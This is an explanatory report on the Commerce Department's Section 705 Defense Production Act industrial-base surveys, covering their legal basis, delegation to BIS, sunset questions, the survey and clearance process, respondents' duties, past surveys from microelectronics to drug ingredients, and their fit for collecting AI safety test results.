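# Commerce Department Section 705 industrial-base surveys: their use, enforcement and suitability for collecting AI safety test results

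## What is a Section 705 survey, and who has the power to send one?

A Section 705 survey is a mandatory questionnaire that the US Department of Commerce sends to companies and other organizations to find out how well an industry can support the national defense. It is named after Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that gives the President powers over domestic industry, most of which expire unless Congress renews them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that also enforces export controls, writes the surveys and analyzes the answers. Past surveys have covered titanium, rare earths, drug ingredients and the Air Force's suppliers. Between 2023 and 2025, the government also tried to use Section 705 to collect safety test results for AI models.

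For one recent survey, BIS was due to start sending notices on 16 November 2026 to roughly 500 organizations in additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing. Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026) describes the survey, drawing on a release from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. A firm that prints replacement parts for ships or aircraft could well be on the list. BIS wants to know what such a firm spends on equipment, how heavily it uses its machines, where it gets its metal powder and how its software fits together. The Pentagon is interested in qualification, the testing a part must pass before the military will accept it. For a printed part, the raw material, machine, software and final shape must all be qualified at once, which can take years and is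 hardest on small suppliers.

BIS regulations require the firm to return a complete answer by the date in the accompanying letter, which also explains the survey's purpose and how BIS will protect the answers. The public announcement of the November survey gives no reply date. BIS allowed 30 days for an earlier survey of strategic materials, including carbon fiber, according to its *Strategic Materials Survey*. In its survey of companies that make or use active drug ingredients, BIS told every organization it contacted that federal law required a response.

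The team that sends these letters has changed its name, so older documents may refer to it differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industrial Base Assessments* page now attributes the work to the Defense Industrial Base Division of the Office of Strategic Industries and Economic Security. An older bureau page uses nearly the same words but attributes the work to the Office of Technology Evaluation.

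### The wording of Section 705(a)

One subsection of the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* gives the President the power to collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A regulation can impose a continuing duty on everyone who fits a description, and BIS chose that route in 2024 when it proposed requiring quarterly reports from AI developers. A subpoena is a formal demand to a named recipient that a court can enforce. The ordinary survey fits most naturally under "otherwise" because it is a questionnaire with a cover letter, and BIS needs a subpoena only if the company fails to answer properly.

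Section 705 lets the President demand information and "reports", and a completed questionnaire is a report. The President may also require "the keeping of such records", so the government could order a company to start recording something it has never tracked. The section also covers inspection of books, premises and property, and sworn testimony. BIS's regulations list all of these as powers of the bureau, and a written questionnaire is a fairly mild use of them.

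BIS can survey "any person", a term it reads broadly. When it published its survey rules in the Federal Register (2015), BIS explained that the term includes universities, charities and labor unions as well as businesses. It also added the federal government to the definition, reasoning that federal agencies do research, testing and repair work that belongs to the industrial base. A company that supplies raw material several transactions before anyone builds the weapon can still receive a survey, because the study may need to identify a shortage of that material.

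Section 705 can be used only to collect information that is "necessary or appropriate", in the President's discretion, to enforcing or administering the DPA. The words "in his discretion" let the President largely decide what meets that test, but the information must still relate to the DPA, so a question that served only some other law should fall outside the power. In practice the limit is loose because the Act defines national defense so broadly. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists military production, energy production, homeland security, space, stockpiling and the protection of critical infrastructure as parts of the definition.

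The third sentence requires the President to secure two conditions by regulation. A competent official must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it begins, and the government must be sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate and authoritative data. BIS reads the second condition narrowly and considers itself free to ask for information identical to what another agency holds, as long as that agency's copy is not available to BIS. The fourth sentence lets federal courts order a person who defies a subpoena to comply.

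Other subsections give recipients some protection. A company can usually keep its original records on its premises if it supplies a certified copy, and anyone the government subpoenas may bring a lawyer.

### The sentence Congress added in 2003

Congress added the second sentence of Section 705(a) in December 2003, long after the rest. It confirms that the President's authority includes obtaining information for "industry studies" of how well the country's industrial base can support the national defense.

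By 2003, Commerce had been running compulsory surveys for nearly two decades. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dates the practice to the mid-1980s in its 2015 rule and to 1986 in its *U.S. Air Force Supply Chain Survey and Assessment*. Those earlier surveys had to rely for their authority on the general language about administering the Act. BIS regards the 2003 sentence as a clarification, and the wording supports this, since Congress wrote that the existing authority "includes" industry studies and did not grant a new one. But the addition could also suggest that the earlier authority was in doubt, because legislatures seldom confirm a power that nobody questions.

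The dispute hardly matters for surveys sent since 2003, because BIS can point to statutory language that describes its work, provided the study assesses industrial capabilities for national defense. A study of powder supplies for 3D printers plainly fits that description, but it is less clear whether collecting the results of an AI safety test does.

### How the power reaches BIS

Section 705 gives the power to the President and mentions neither the Commerce Department nor BIS. BIS holds the power through a chain of delegation.

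The President's Section 705 authority reaches the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mainly through Executive Order 13603, which President Obama issued on 16 March 2012. BIS cites the order alongside Section 705 whenever it explains its authority, for instance in *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, a justification it wrote for the Office of Management and Budget. The 2015 rule specifically cites section 104 of the order as the basis for the studies. Section 802 allows officials who receive Defense Production Act (DPA) powers to delegate them further. The Secretary of Commerce has used this to give the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, the President's authority over the confidentiality of survey answers.

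The delegation of the subpoena power is less clear. In the end of the order, which the U.S. Code reproduces, section 802(b) delegates the Section 705 subpoena power "with respect to" authorities in parts II and III of the order, authorities in its section 702, and certain Treasury functions. It does not list section 104, which BIS cites as the basis for its studies and whose number places it in part I. A company could therefore argue that the President never delegated the subpoena power for industry studies. However, the order says the delegated authorities "shall include" those listed, which leaves room for others, and BIS's 2015 rule states that it may subpoena a company that does not answer a survey. Still, the order's text is narrower on this point than BIS's description of its own powers.

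A President can also change this chain of delegation without asking Congress. In 2020, for the response to COVID-19, President Trump delegated powers under the same part of the DPA to the Secretaries of Health and Human Services and of Homeland Security and to the head of a federal development-finance agency. Section 705 does not reserve industrial-base surveys for BIS, which conducts them under an executive order and by long practice.

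### What the 2015 rule added

For about thirty years, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and its predecessors sent compulsory surveys without a dedicated part of the Code of Federal Regulations to explain them. BIS issued one, 15 CFR Part 702, in July 2015, and it took effect on 14 August. BIS now reproduces it on a page for survey recipients, next to the citation of Section 705.

BIS received only two public comments on its draft rule. One commenter called the DPA outdated, and the other digressed into insurance law. BIS made no substantive changes to the draft.

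BIS said the rule created no new burden because it required nobody to supply anything that the statute did not already require. In the rule, BIS mostly published standards it had kept as internal policy. These include the grounds for an exemption, such as having no physical presence in the United States, having no connection with the subject of the survey, or being less than a year old. A company that gives totals instead of the specific figures requested has not complied. A non-disclosure agreement with a customer does not excuse a company from answering, because the statutory duty overrides it. BIS also wrote down its practice of treating every survey response as confidential under Section 705(d), which means that responses are protected from disclosure, not that they are classified.

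Section 705(a) requires regulations to ensure that each inquiry has a defined scope and does not duplicate good existing data. BIS wrote section 702.2 of its Part 702 rule to implement that requirement. In the same document, it described its surveys as "one-time exercises" whose recipients vary greatly from one study to the next. That description fits the 3D-printing survey but is a poor match for the quarterly AI reports that BIS later proposed to add to the same regulations.

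### Is the power in force?

Congress will very probably renew the Defense Production Act (DPA), though only for a short period. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts at least 53 renewals of DPA provisions since 1950. Congress has also let provisions lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025.

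A four-month renewal ended the 2025 lapse and ran to 30 January 2026. In December 2025, Congress used the annual defense authorization act to move the expiry date to 30 September 2026. On 2 September 2026, the President signed H.R. 6500, a stopgap funding law. The summary in the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) describes funding for federal agencies through 11 December 2026 and extensions for "a broad range of programs", but does not mention the DPA.

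The best evidence for the DPA's new expiry date is a 2 August draft of the legislation, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Section 2004 replaces 30 September with 11 December 2026 in the DPA's sunset clause. This is not proof, because a draft can change before enactment. But the draft's extension of a cybersecurity information-sharing law matches what *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported about the package the day before the President signed it.

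Agencies have also behaved as though the Act is still in force. The additive-manufacturing survey went ahead under Section 705 in November. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), an interim rule based on another section of the DPA, was due for publication on 4 December.

There is no sign of an extension beyond 11 December. In late October, The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) still gave that as the date when government funding and several major authorizations expire. H.R. 7688, which is before Congress, would extend the DPA to 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but it had no companion bill in the Senate as of 13 August, according to the Congressional Research Service.

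### The two-year clause

The survey power might outlast these deadlines. Section 705 gives it to the President "while this chapter is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter", and "this chapter" means the whole DPA. None of the amendments listed in the Code changes this clause, which suggests that it dates from 1950. Read by itself, the clause would let BIS keep sending surveys until December 2028 even if the rest of the Act expired on 11 December 2026.

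The obstacle is Section 717, the sunset clause. The Congressional Research Service lists four DPA provisions that are exempt from the sunset, and Section 705 is not one of them. An editorial note under Section 705 in the U.S. Code also refers readers to Section 717(a) for the section's termination. If Section 705 ends on the sunset date, its two-year clause presumably ends with it.

That would leave the clause without effect, which courts generally try to avoid when interpreting a statute. Under a middle reading, the clause would give the government time to finish enforcing the DPA after it lapses. Section 705 allows only inquiries that help to enforce or administer the Act, and once it has lapsed, most of what remains to enforce concerns past conduct. Section 706 preserves lawsuits and prosecutions over violations that occurred before the Act ended, even if the government brings them later.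 Two more years of investigative power would suit those cases better than a new industry study, although the 2003 sentence puts such studies within the President's authority "under this section" and makes no exception for the final two years.

The government could also argue that the two-year period never starts, because four provisions have no expiry date and "this chapter" therefore always remains partly in effect. That argument seems weak, because it would make Section 705 permanent even though Congress left it off the list of permanent provisions.

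BIS did not resolve the matter when it wrote Part 702, which repeats the list of powers from Section 705(a) but omits the words about how long they last. The Congressional Research Service also does not discuss the two-year clause in its account of the sunset. The relation between the two sections is best treated as an open question.

This question could arise in practice for the 3D-printing companies. If BIS gave them 30 days, as it has before, a firm that received its notice on 16 November must reply by 16 December, five days after the Act's apparent expiry. If the Act has not been renewed by then, a company that did not want to answer could argue that its duty to do so had ended with the Act, and the government would cite the two-year clause in response.

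## How does a survey run, from an agency's request to a published report?

A survey usually starts when another agency needs information about an industry but cannot require companies to provide it. The survey of active drug ingredients, the substances that give medicines their effect, started this way. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS To Conduct Assessment Of U.S. Active Pharmaceutical Ingredient Industrial Base* (2024), the request came from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, the part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that prepares for health emergencies. HHS wanted to find the weak points in the supply of these ingredients, and the government planned to use the answers when deciding what to fund.

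The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does similar work for the Defense Department, the armed services, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA. In 2025, BIS told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal requests for information, that many agencies can no longer afford such surveys and have no legal power to compel answers. Congress sometimes orders a study itself. For example, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 required a 2022 survey of about 1,000 microelectronics organizations, according to the survey's clearance file, BIS's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment*.

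### Setting the scope

BIS staff must first settle the survey's scope and purpose. BIS limited the drug survey to "small-molecule" ingredients, meaning compounds of low molecular weight. It listed more than 80 of them on the form, from acetaminophen to the antifungal voriconazole.

The staff must also check for existing data, but BIS still asks for some information the government already has. For example, companies give the Census Bureau basic facts such as their addresses, but the law bars the Census Bureau from releasing information about a specific company, so BIS asks again. In the drug survey, BIS also asked for the year and type of each plant's latest inspection by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of HHS, the department that wanted the study. BIS may not have had access to the FDA's records, or it may have found it easier to have each company enter the information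 next to the plant's name.

BIS then drafts the questions, tests them with government and university experts and with companies in the industry, visits some facilities, and revises the form. For the microelectronics survey this took several months, and BIS gave OMB the names of a dozen officials and a dozen people from industry who had taken part. The list included people from Intel, Micron and Samsung, so large companies helped shape the questions before smaller ones saw them.

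### Choosing who must answer

BIS and the requesting agency choose respondents by how likely they are to have relevant information. According to the Federal Register notice in which BIS issued its rules, an organization can qualify if it makes, distributes, buys, uses or researches the product, or advises others about it, and its link to the industry can be indirect.

In the drug survey, BIS included distributors, customers and suppliers of raw materials as well as the companies that make the ingredients. One section of the form covers 258 starting chemicals, including methanol, urea and lactose, so a bulk chemical company that has never sold a medicine could have to answer. A university laboratory or a government body that develops manufacturing methods could also have to answer.

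The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not normally survey a random sample. It told the Office of Management and Budget in 2025 that it would not use statistical methods, although in 2019 it had said that it might use them to select respondents for some surveys. BIS can also survey a whole category. For its *Critical Facilities Survey*, it required a response from every location with a facility that the Defense Security Service had cleared for classified work.

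### Approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act

BIS also needs OMB's approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which applies when an agency puts identical questions to ten or more people or organizations outside the federal government. Under OMB's regulations, the count includes everyone the agency contacts within 12 months. A request to all or most of an industry is presumed to reach at least ten, so an agency that writes to every maker of a part cannot skip approval by guessing that there are only a few.

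When OMB approves a request, it issues a control number with an expiry date, and BIS prints both on the cover of the survey. If a survey that needs approval does not show a currently valid number, nobody has to answer it, and the government cannot penalize anyone for ignoring it. A company can raise this defense at any stage, including in court. BIS also prints the rule about control numbers on the cover, directly below its warning that failure to respond can lead to a fine or prison.

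BIS used to get a separate approval for each survey, which could take a long time. It now uses a generic clearance, a single approval that covers a group of similar surveys. The Department of Commerce (2002) was already using the clearance's control number, 0694-0119, for its industry assessments in March 2002, before BIS took its current name.

OMB's approval under this number sets an allowance of responses and hours, from which BIS deducts each new survey. In 2022 the allowance was 28,000 responses and 308,000 hours. The microelectronics survey needed 1,000 responses at 16 hours each, or 16,000 hours, which left 27,000 responses and 292,000 hours. BIS still had to send OMB a written justification for that survey, but it did not have to publish a separate notice inviting public comment.

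This saves time, but it gives the public little chance to object to a particular survey. People can comment when BIS renews the clearance every three years, but they may not know which industries BIS will survey next. For the latest renewal, BIS opened a 60-day comment period on 13 June 2025 with *Agency Information Collection Activities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). It received one comment, which it told OMB was unrelated to the surveys. On 28 August it published a second *Agency Information Collection Activities* notice (2025), which gave the public another 30 days. Companies have a better chance to influence the questions earlier, when BIS tests the draft, but only if BIS consults them.

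The drug survey's cover shows an expiry date of 30 September 2025, and BIS used the two notices to ask OMB to extend the approval past that date. BIS has promised to print the current expiry date on every survey, so a company that receives one now can see from the cover whether the approval is still valid. In its request, BIS listed five surveys it had run since the previous renewal: two on semiconductors and microelectronics, two on drug ingredients and influenza vaccine, and a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment".

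### How much work BIS expects

BIS estimates that a survey takes 8 to 14 hours to complete. The midpoint is 11 hours, and BIS multiplies it by the 28,000 responses it expects in a year:

28,000 × 11 = 308,000 hours

The number of responses looks more like a ceiling than a forecast. BIS gave the same totals in its 2016 and 2019 notices, both titled *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*. It also told OMB that it runs at most three assessments at a time. Three surveys the size of the microelectronics one would reach about 3,000 organizations, roughly a tenth of the ceiling, though a survey of every cleared defense facility would presumably come much closer to it.

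BIS may be underestimating the hours each response takes. It estimated 16 hours for the microelectronics survey and 20 for the drug survey, both above its own range, compared with 10 for the Critical Facilities Survey. BIS says its estimates reflect feedback from respondents. It should be able to check them, because the last page of each form has a question about how many hours the company spent.

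BIS estimates that the surveys cost respondents $13,347,180 a year. It assumed that 75 percent of recipients would answer, which reduces the total to 231,000 hours, and multiplied those hours by $57.78, the hourly pay of a mid-level federal employee. At that rate, the 20 hours for the drug survey would cost a company about $1,160.

BIS's estimates of the government's own costs are harder to reconcile. In 2025, BIS told OMB that its surveys cost the government $576,876 a year. In 2022, it had estimated about $1.26 million for the microelectronics survey alone, including $796,800 for "compliance support", which is not in the 2025 estimate.

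### What a drug company had to fill in

Each respondent gets a personalized letter, signed by a BIS manager, and a sheet describing the project. The letter directs the company to a web page that has the survey in Excel and PDF. The company must complete the Excel version. The PDF is only meant to help its staff gather the information, and BIS makes anyone who returns it start again in Excel.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's drug questionnaire has 21 pages and 15 numbered sections. A company that makes acetaminophen at one U.S. plant, for example, would first give its own details, including everyone who holds 5 percent or more of the voting rights in its ultimate parent company. It would then list the plant, how much of the plant's capacity it used in 2023, and the inspection details.

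Next it would find acetaminophen on the list of drugs and state whether anyone else could supply the same product, choosing from a menu that runs from "Sole Global Source" to existing competitors both in the United States and abroad. It would have to enter:

- the kilograms it made in 2023, the share it sold in the United States and the average revenue per unit
- the output it expects in 2027 and the main obstacle to making more
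- the five inputs the product depends on most

For each item it buys, the company names its main supplier and gives the supplier's country, the average wait for delivery in weeks and the share of the item that this supplier provides. It also says how worried it is about getting the item between 2025 and 2030. It must name its ten largest customers and give the share of its sales that goes to each. BIS does not accept "Not Applicable" in this part.

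The rest of the form covers the wider business. The company describes up to ten supply disruptions and up to 20 quality problems from 2023 and 2024, names its research partners, and counts its staff and vacancies in ten occupations. It also lists government support it has received, at home and abroad. The financial section requires sales, profits, assets, debts and research spending for each year from 2020 to 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it usually requests three years of past data and one year of estimates, so this form goes somewhat further back, and it asks for forecasts of output and staffing much further ahead. BIS tells respondents that it treats forecasts as speculative and that their individual answers will not affect whether they can get government funding.

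Most of these answers are numbers, names or choices from a menu. BIS keeps open-ended questions to a minimum because it finds that they take respondents the most time and yield the least. The format suits information already in a company's accounts or purchasing system, and BIS expects nearly all respondents to have the data on a computer.

Other surveys use much the same headings, with additions to suit the requesting agency. The questionnaire for the Critical Facilities Survey, also titled *Defense Industrial Base Assessment*, has a long section on security because the partner was a defense security agency. BIS asked each location how many physical and cyber incidents it had recorded in each of three years. It also required respondents to mark which security measures they used from a list that included "Penetration Tests and Red Team Exercises", in which people attack an organization's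 systems to find weaknesses. The list had no place to report what those tests found.

### The duty to answer

Section 702.4 of the BIS rules requires recipients to return a complete and adequate answer on time. Companies had 30 calendar days to answer the Critical Facilities Survey.

A company's answers must be as specific as the questions, so it cannot send its whole customer list when BIS asks who buys one product. BIS relaxes this requirement for some small businesses, which may be able to give summary financial figures where larger companies must complete a full balance sheet and income statement.

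An executive, or someone else authorized to act for the organization, must certify on the last page that the answers are complete and correct "to the best of his/her knowledge". Next to the certification, BIS cites a separate law that makes it a crime to willfully make a false statement to a federal agency. An honest mistake should not violate that law.

This duty overrides private non-disclosure agreements, so the acetaminophen maker must name its main supplier even if it has promised to keep the name secret. The supplier cannot block the disclosure and must rely on the government to protect the information.

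BIS may exempt an organization that is very new, has no presence in the United States, has no connection with the subject, or stopped operating more than 12 months before it received the survey. It may also exempt one if extenuating circumstances make an answer impractical, or if it decides, taking everything into account, that answering would take too much time. The organization must support its request with facts and documents. BIS can refuse even an organization that clearly fits one of these descriptions, because the rule provides only that BIS "may" grant an exemption. Trade secrets and commercial sensitivity are not on the list, so an organization that objects on those grounds would have to present them as extenuating circumstances. That seems unlikely to work, because BIS already promises to keep every answer confidential.

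A company that needs more time can ask for an extension, generally of no more than two weeks. BIS must be satisfied that the company needs the time and is making reasonable progress, and that the delay will not hold up the study. The company can ask again if it still cannot finish. With a 30-day deadline and one two-week extension, it would have about six weeks.

Requesting an exemption does not extend the deadline, however. If a company asks on day 29 and BIS refuses on day 35, the company's response is already five days late. BIS therefore advises companies to keep working on the survey until they hear back. On its web page for the drug survey, *U.S. Active Pharmaceutical Ingredient Survey*, BIS encourages companies to contact its support staff with any questions and offers to work with those that have difficulty.

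### From the returned form to the report

BIS checks the responses and can return any that are incomplete or inadequate, with a new deadline. A company that ignores the survey risks a subpoena.

For the microelectronics survey, BIS planned to put the answers into a database so that analysts could look for patterns across companies, such as several manufacturers depending on the same supplier. A manufacturer may not see such a pattern itself, because it usually doesn't know who supplies its competitors. This is the main reason to require companies to name their suppliers and customers instead of asking for a general opinion of their supply chains.

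The published report contains only combined figures. In its *U.S. Microelectronics Industry Survey and Assessment Overview*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promised respondents that no public report would name their organization or disclose its proprietary information. Reports also make recommendations. For the drug study, BIS said it would propose ways to make the supply of ingredients more resilient in a health emergency. Respondents are not paid, but they can get a copy of the public version on request.

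BIS says it typically delivers a final report 12 to 18 months after the formal request. The drug study was slower. BIS announced it in 2024, planned to send the survey that winter, and promised a public report by summer 2026, close to two years after the announcement. The data in a report can also predate the study, since much of the drug questionnaire covered production and sales in 2023.

Some reports are not published in full. The microelectronics study was for Congress, and BIS warned in advance that the report might be classified. If it were, the companies that supplied the data would see only the aggregated results that BIS chose to release.

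## What has the Commerce Department used these surveys to find out?

In most of its surveys, the Commerce Department has tried to find out whether an industry can supply what the military needs, where that industry gets its supplies, and how much comes from abroad. In a handful, it has also asked companies how they protect their systems and what problems they have found in their own checks. These are the closest precedents for collecting AI safety test results, which are more like a company's record of security problems than its production figures.

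### How many surveys has BIS run?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has published several totals, which do not all count the same thing. Its *Supporting Statement* for a telecommunications survey, from late 2010, counted about 42 assessments in the previous 20 years. In 2016, BIS told defense contractors that it had completed more than 50 assessments since 1986. It reported over 60 surveys and assessments combined in 2019, and nearly 100 over 30 years in 2022. The latest total, from its *Frequently Asked Questions* page for chip companies, is more than 60 assessments and 150 surveys since 1986. That page was still online in November 2025.

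BIS probably changed how it counts surveys and assessments between 2019 and 2022. Its figures for those years imply some 40 new ones in three years, which is hard to believe because the office runs at most three assessments at a time and takes a year or more over each. An assessment is a study of one industry and can involve several questionnaires (the telecommunications study had two). One questionnaire can also lead to several reports, as did a 2012 survey of the space industry. "Over 60 assessments" and "150 surveys" can therefore both be right, but adding them together makes no sense.

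None of these totals counts survey recipients. The 28,000 responses a year that BIS reports to OMB is a planning allowance. Surveys also vary too much in size for an average to be useful. BIS sent about 10,000 questionnaires for one study in the 2010s and surveyed ten companies for another.

### Subjects and sponsors

A page that the Bureau of Industry and Security had online in 2020 lists 69 completed reports, dated from 1986 to 2019. In 1986 and 1987, Commerce studied bearings, precision optics, industrial fasteners and metal castings, working on two of the studies with a group of senior military supply officers. In 1993 and 1994, it studied what it called critical technologies, including advanced ceramics, composites, superconductors, optoelectronics and artificial intelligence. The list gives only a title for the 1994 AI study and does not record whether Commerce compelled anyone to answer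 questions for it.

In the early 2000s, the surveys expanded to cover biotechnology, parachutes, welding and equipment for people with disabilities. From about 2010, many of the studies were about weaknesses in supply chains: counterfeit electronics, parts that manufacturers had stopped making, and foreign sources of health supplies. Commerce also studied the international market for encryption software in 1995 with the National Security Agency (NSA), and in 2020 BIS was assessing the software in infrastructure networks.

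BIS has surveyed some industries repeatedly, although it calls its surveys one-time exercises. The list includes four bearing studies between 1986 and 2001, and four reviews of the makers of cartridge and propellant devices, the small explosive charges that fire an ejection seat, in 1995, 2000, 2006 and 2013. The device reviews are the closest on the list to regular reporting, and they came five to seven years apart. The AI reports that BIS proposed in 2024 would have been quarterly.

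At first the requests came mainly from the military services, and most of the work still concerns defense. By 2017, however, requests came from across the government. At an industry conference that May, BIS analysts Boylan and Phillips (2017) presented the program and listed a circuit-board study for a Navy center, a rocket-propulsion study for NASA, and a study of textiles, clothing and footwear for the Senate. The FBI had asked for help with a survey about hacking, and the Commerce Department itself had requested a study of integrated circuits.

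### Overlap with import investigations

Some of the 69 reports come from a different legal process, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the Secretary of Commerce investigate how imports of a product affect national security. The Secretary has 270 days to report, and if the Secretary finds a threat, the President can restrict the imports with tariffs or quotas. Nine titles on the list follow the wording of that law. Three are about crude oil (1989, 1994 and 1999), and the others are about bearings (1988), uranium and plastic-molding machines (both 1989), gears (1992), ceramic semiconductor packages (1993), and iron ore and semi-finished steel (2001). Boylan and Phillips told the conference that the office that ran the surveys was also handling the steel and aluminum investigations in 2017.

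It is harder to establish whether Commerce used companies' Section 705 answers in any of these cases. Commerce dated its first bearing study two years before its report on bearing imports, and it assessed the gear industry a year before it reported on gear imports. The list shows only that the subjects overlap, though the analysts would naturally have used what they had just collected. Boylan and Phillips did not connect either metals case with a particular survey. This matters to respondents because a supply survey normally ends in recommendations, while a Section 232 investigation can end in a tariff on the materials they buy.

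### What defense suppliers make and buy

The Pentagon's office for industrial policy requested the "sector-by-sector, tier-by-tier" survey, one of the broadest supply studies, as military budgets were adjusting to the end of two wars. A tier is a level in the supply chain. The company that sells a finished aircraft to the Air Force is at the top, and a workshop that machines a bracket for one of its suppliers may be several tiers down. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the survey concentrated on aircraft, ground systems (including vehicles), missiles, missile defense, shipbuilding and services. Another round covered the equipment the military uses for command, communications and surveillance.

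The Pentagon wanted to know which skills and factories it might lose as it cut spending, and it planned to use the results in budgeting and in choosing where to invest. BIS warned that many recipients would not think of themselves as defense businesses, because they sold nothing directly to the government. It also told companies that had received several letters to reply separately for each facility, since a company-wide total could hide that only one plant makes a critical part.

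The government also knew little about the lower tiers of the space supply chain, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), even though military, intelligence, civil and commercial programs all depended on it. In June 2012, BIS began its space industry "Deep Dive" for the Air Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. BIS finished its analysis by February 2015, after publishing separate reports on the effects of export controls, on employment and on small businesses.

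The first report, in February 2014, was about export controls, so BIS was using a compulsory survey to examine the effects of rules that it helps administer. The survey also asked respondents whether they wanted information about government programs that could help them compete. BIS then sent packages on subjects such as financing, export licensing and worker training to more than 1,300 of them.

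Most surveys produce recommendations that other agencies may or may not take up. BIS went further with the C-17, a military transport aircraft that Boeing built in Long Beach, California, until the plant shut down in 2015. The Defense Department's Office of Economic Adjustment and the city wanted to know how the closure would affect the suppliers. Boylan and Phillips mapped 650 of them at 728 sites. During the two-year project, BIS also arranged for spare tools and equipment from the plant to go to community colleges and training centers.

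### Titanium, carbon fiber and rare earths

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did the strategic materials survey at the request of the Defense Department and its supply agency, the Defense Logistics Agency. The survey started with materials instead of finished weapons. BIS selected titanium, magnesium, two types of carbon-fiber material, and five rare earth elements, including neodymium and dysprosium. The Defense Department considered all of them important to its programs.

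The suppliers reported their finances, staff, production capacity, research, sales to government and commercial customers, and anything that they alone could supply. Recipients of the rare-earth questionnaire included indirect suppliers, and BIS wanted answers from universities, nonprofits and government agencies as well as companies. BIS published a report on carbon fiber in late 2015 and two more, on titanium and rare earths, in 2016. The list of completed assessments has no separate report on magnesium.

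The Defense Department intended to use the results for buying and planning, to make sure it could still get these materials when it needed them. That requires figures from the whole market, because two manufacturers may unknowingly rely on the same source of neodymium.

### Chips, by order of Congress

The microelectronics assessment has an unusually firm legal basis. In Section 9904 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, Congress ordered the Commerce Department to assess the industry using a mandatory survey under Section 705. Most requests come from other agencies, which rely on BIS's general authority to study the industrial base.

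It also chose much of the subject matter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *U.S. Microelectronics Industrial Base Assessment* explains that the survey had to cover how companies design, make and use microelectronics. BIS wanted to know how the roughly 1,000 organizations surveyed depended on each other, which parts were becoming hard to find because manufacturers had stopped making them, and where companies relied on foreign sources or critical minerals.

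The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed its first report in December 2023 and made it public, despite having warned that it might have to classify the report. The work led directly to a second survey, on older types of Chinese-made chips. According to *BIS Microelectronics Assessments*, the bureau announced this survey after releasing the report and began collecting data in January 2024. It also continued the original assessment, with a new focus on the materials and equipment that chip factories need.

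These older types, known as mature-node or legacy chips, are cheaper and less advanced than the processors that train AI models, but many ordinary products contain them. In its Frequently Asked Questions, BIS worried that China was adding capacity so quickly that its chips could flood the American market and make it impossible to secure a domestic supply, even with government subsidies. BIS therefore needed to know who was using Chinese chips, including companies that had unknowingly bought them inside another company's component.

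A company that lacked some of the data about its supply chain could say so on the form, and BIS told it not to ask its suppliers. This kept the work down to an estimated 12 to 16 hours, but it left some important gaps in the answers because BIS could learn only what respondents already knew.

### Medicines and other recent surveys

BIS surveyed makers of active drug ingredients for much the same reason that it surveyed chip companies: the government feared that it depended on suppliers it did not know about. BIS had surveyed healthcare infrastructure in 2010, and the following year it assessed foreign sources of health-related supplies for the Department of Homeland Security. In the drug ingredient survey, conducted for HHS, it went much further into the chemistry of individual drugs. That questionnaire is mainly about supply, but its questions about quality problems and plant inspections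 come closer to technical performance than anything in the strategic materials survey.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has also recently assessed influenza vaccines and frontier AI (the most advanced AI models). Its latest mandatory survey, on 3D printing, is mainly about equipment and materials, but it also has a technical side because the Pentagon is interested in qualification.

### Security questions for defense contractors

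When a security agency requests a study, BIS may add questions about security to its usual ones. The largest example is the Critical Facilities Survey, which BIS ran for the Defense Security Service, the agency that oversaw contractors with facilities cleared for classified work. The service had been mapping defense supply chains for several years, but BIS said it had not captured their full depth and breadth. BIS set out to survey all roughly 13,000 cleared facilities. It began sending the survey in July 2015, in waves of about 1,000, and had sent 10,000 by May 2017. Boylan and Phillips presented interim results from 6,884 respondents.

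The respondents provided products or services in all 210 areas BIS had listed, from computer software to sonar buoys. About 8 percent of respondents (557) identified foreign inputs, including circuit boards, fiber optics and GPS modules. They named 1,239 inputs from 82 countries. Canada came first with 214, and China was sixth with 56.

Other findings reflected the sponsor's concern with foreign influence and access to secrets. Among the respondents, 212 organizations had taken part in a total of 477 mergers, acquisitions, divestitures or joint ventures with foreign entities. Twenty of the joint ventures were with entities in China. The facilities also employed 26,958 people who were not U.S. citizens, including 125 Iranian citizens at 72 facilities. Because the survey covered whole locations, these people did not necessarily work in the cleared areas. An agency that protects classified work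 could use such figures to decide where to look more closely.

The cybersecurity questions are more relevant to AI. BIS asked each respondent which of 20 security measures it had in place. Penetration tests and red-team exercises were the least common at companies of every size:

| Annual sales | Respondents | Used penetration tests or red-team exercises |
|---|---:|---:|
| Under $25 million | 5,353 | 13% |
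| $25 million to $100 million | 879 | 30% |
| Over $100 million | 652 | 59% |

Together, these figures mean that about one respondent in five did this kind of testing. BIS could use that result to see where the practice was rare but not how secure any respondent was, because a company whose testers had broken into every system would have checked the same box as one whose testers had failed to break in.

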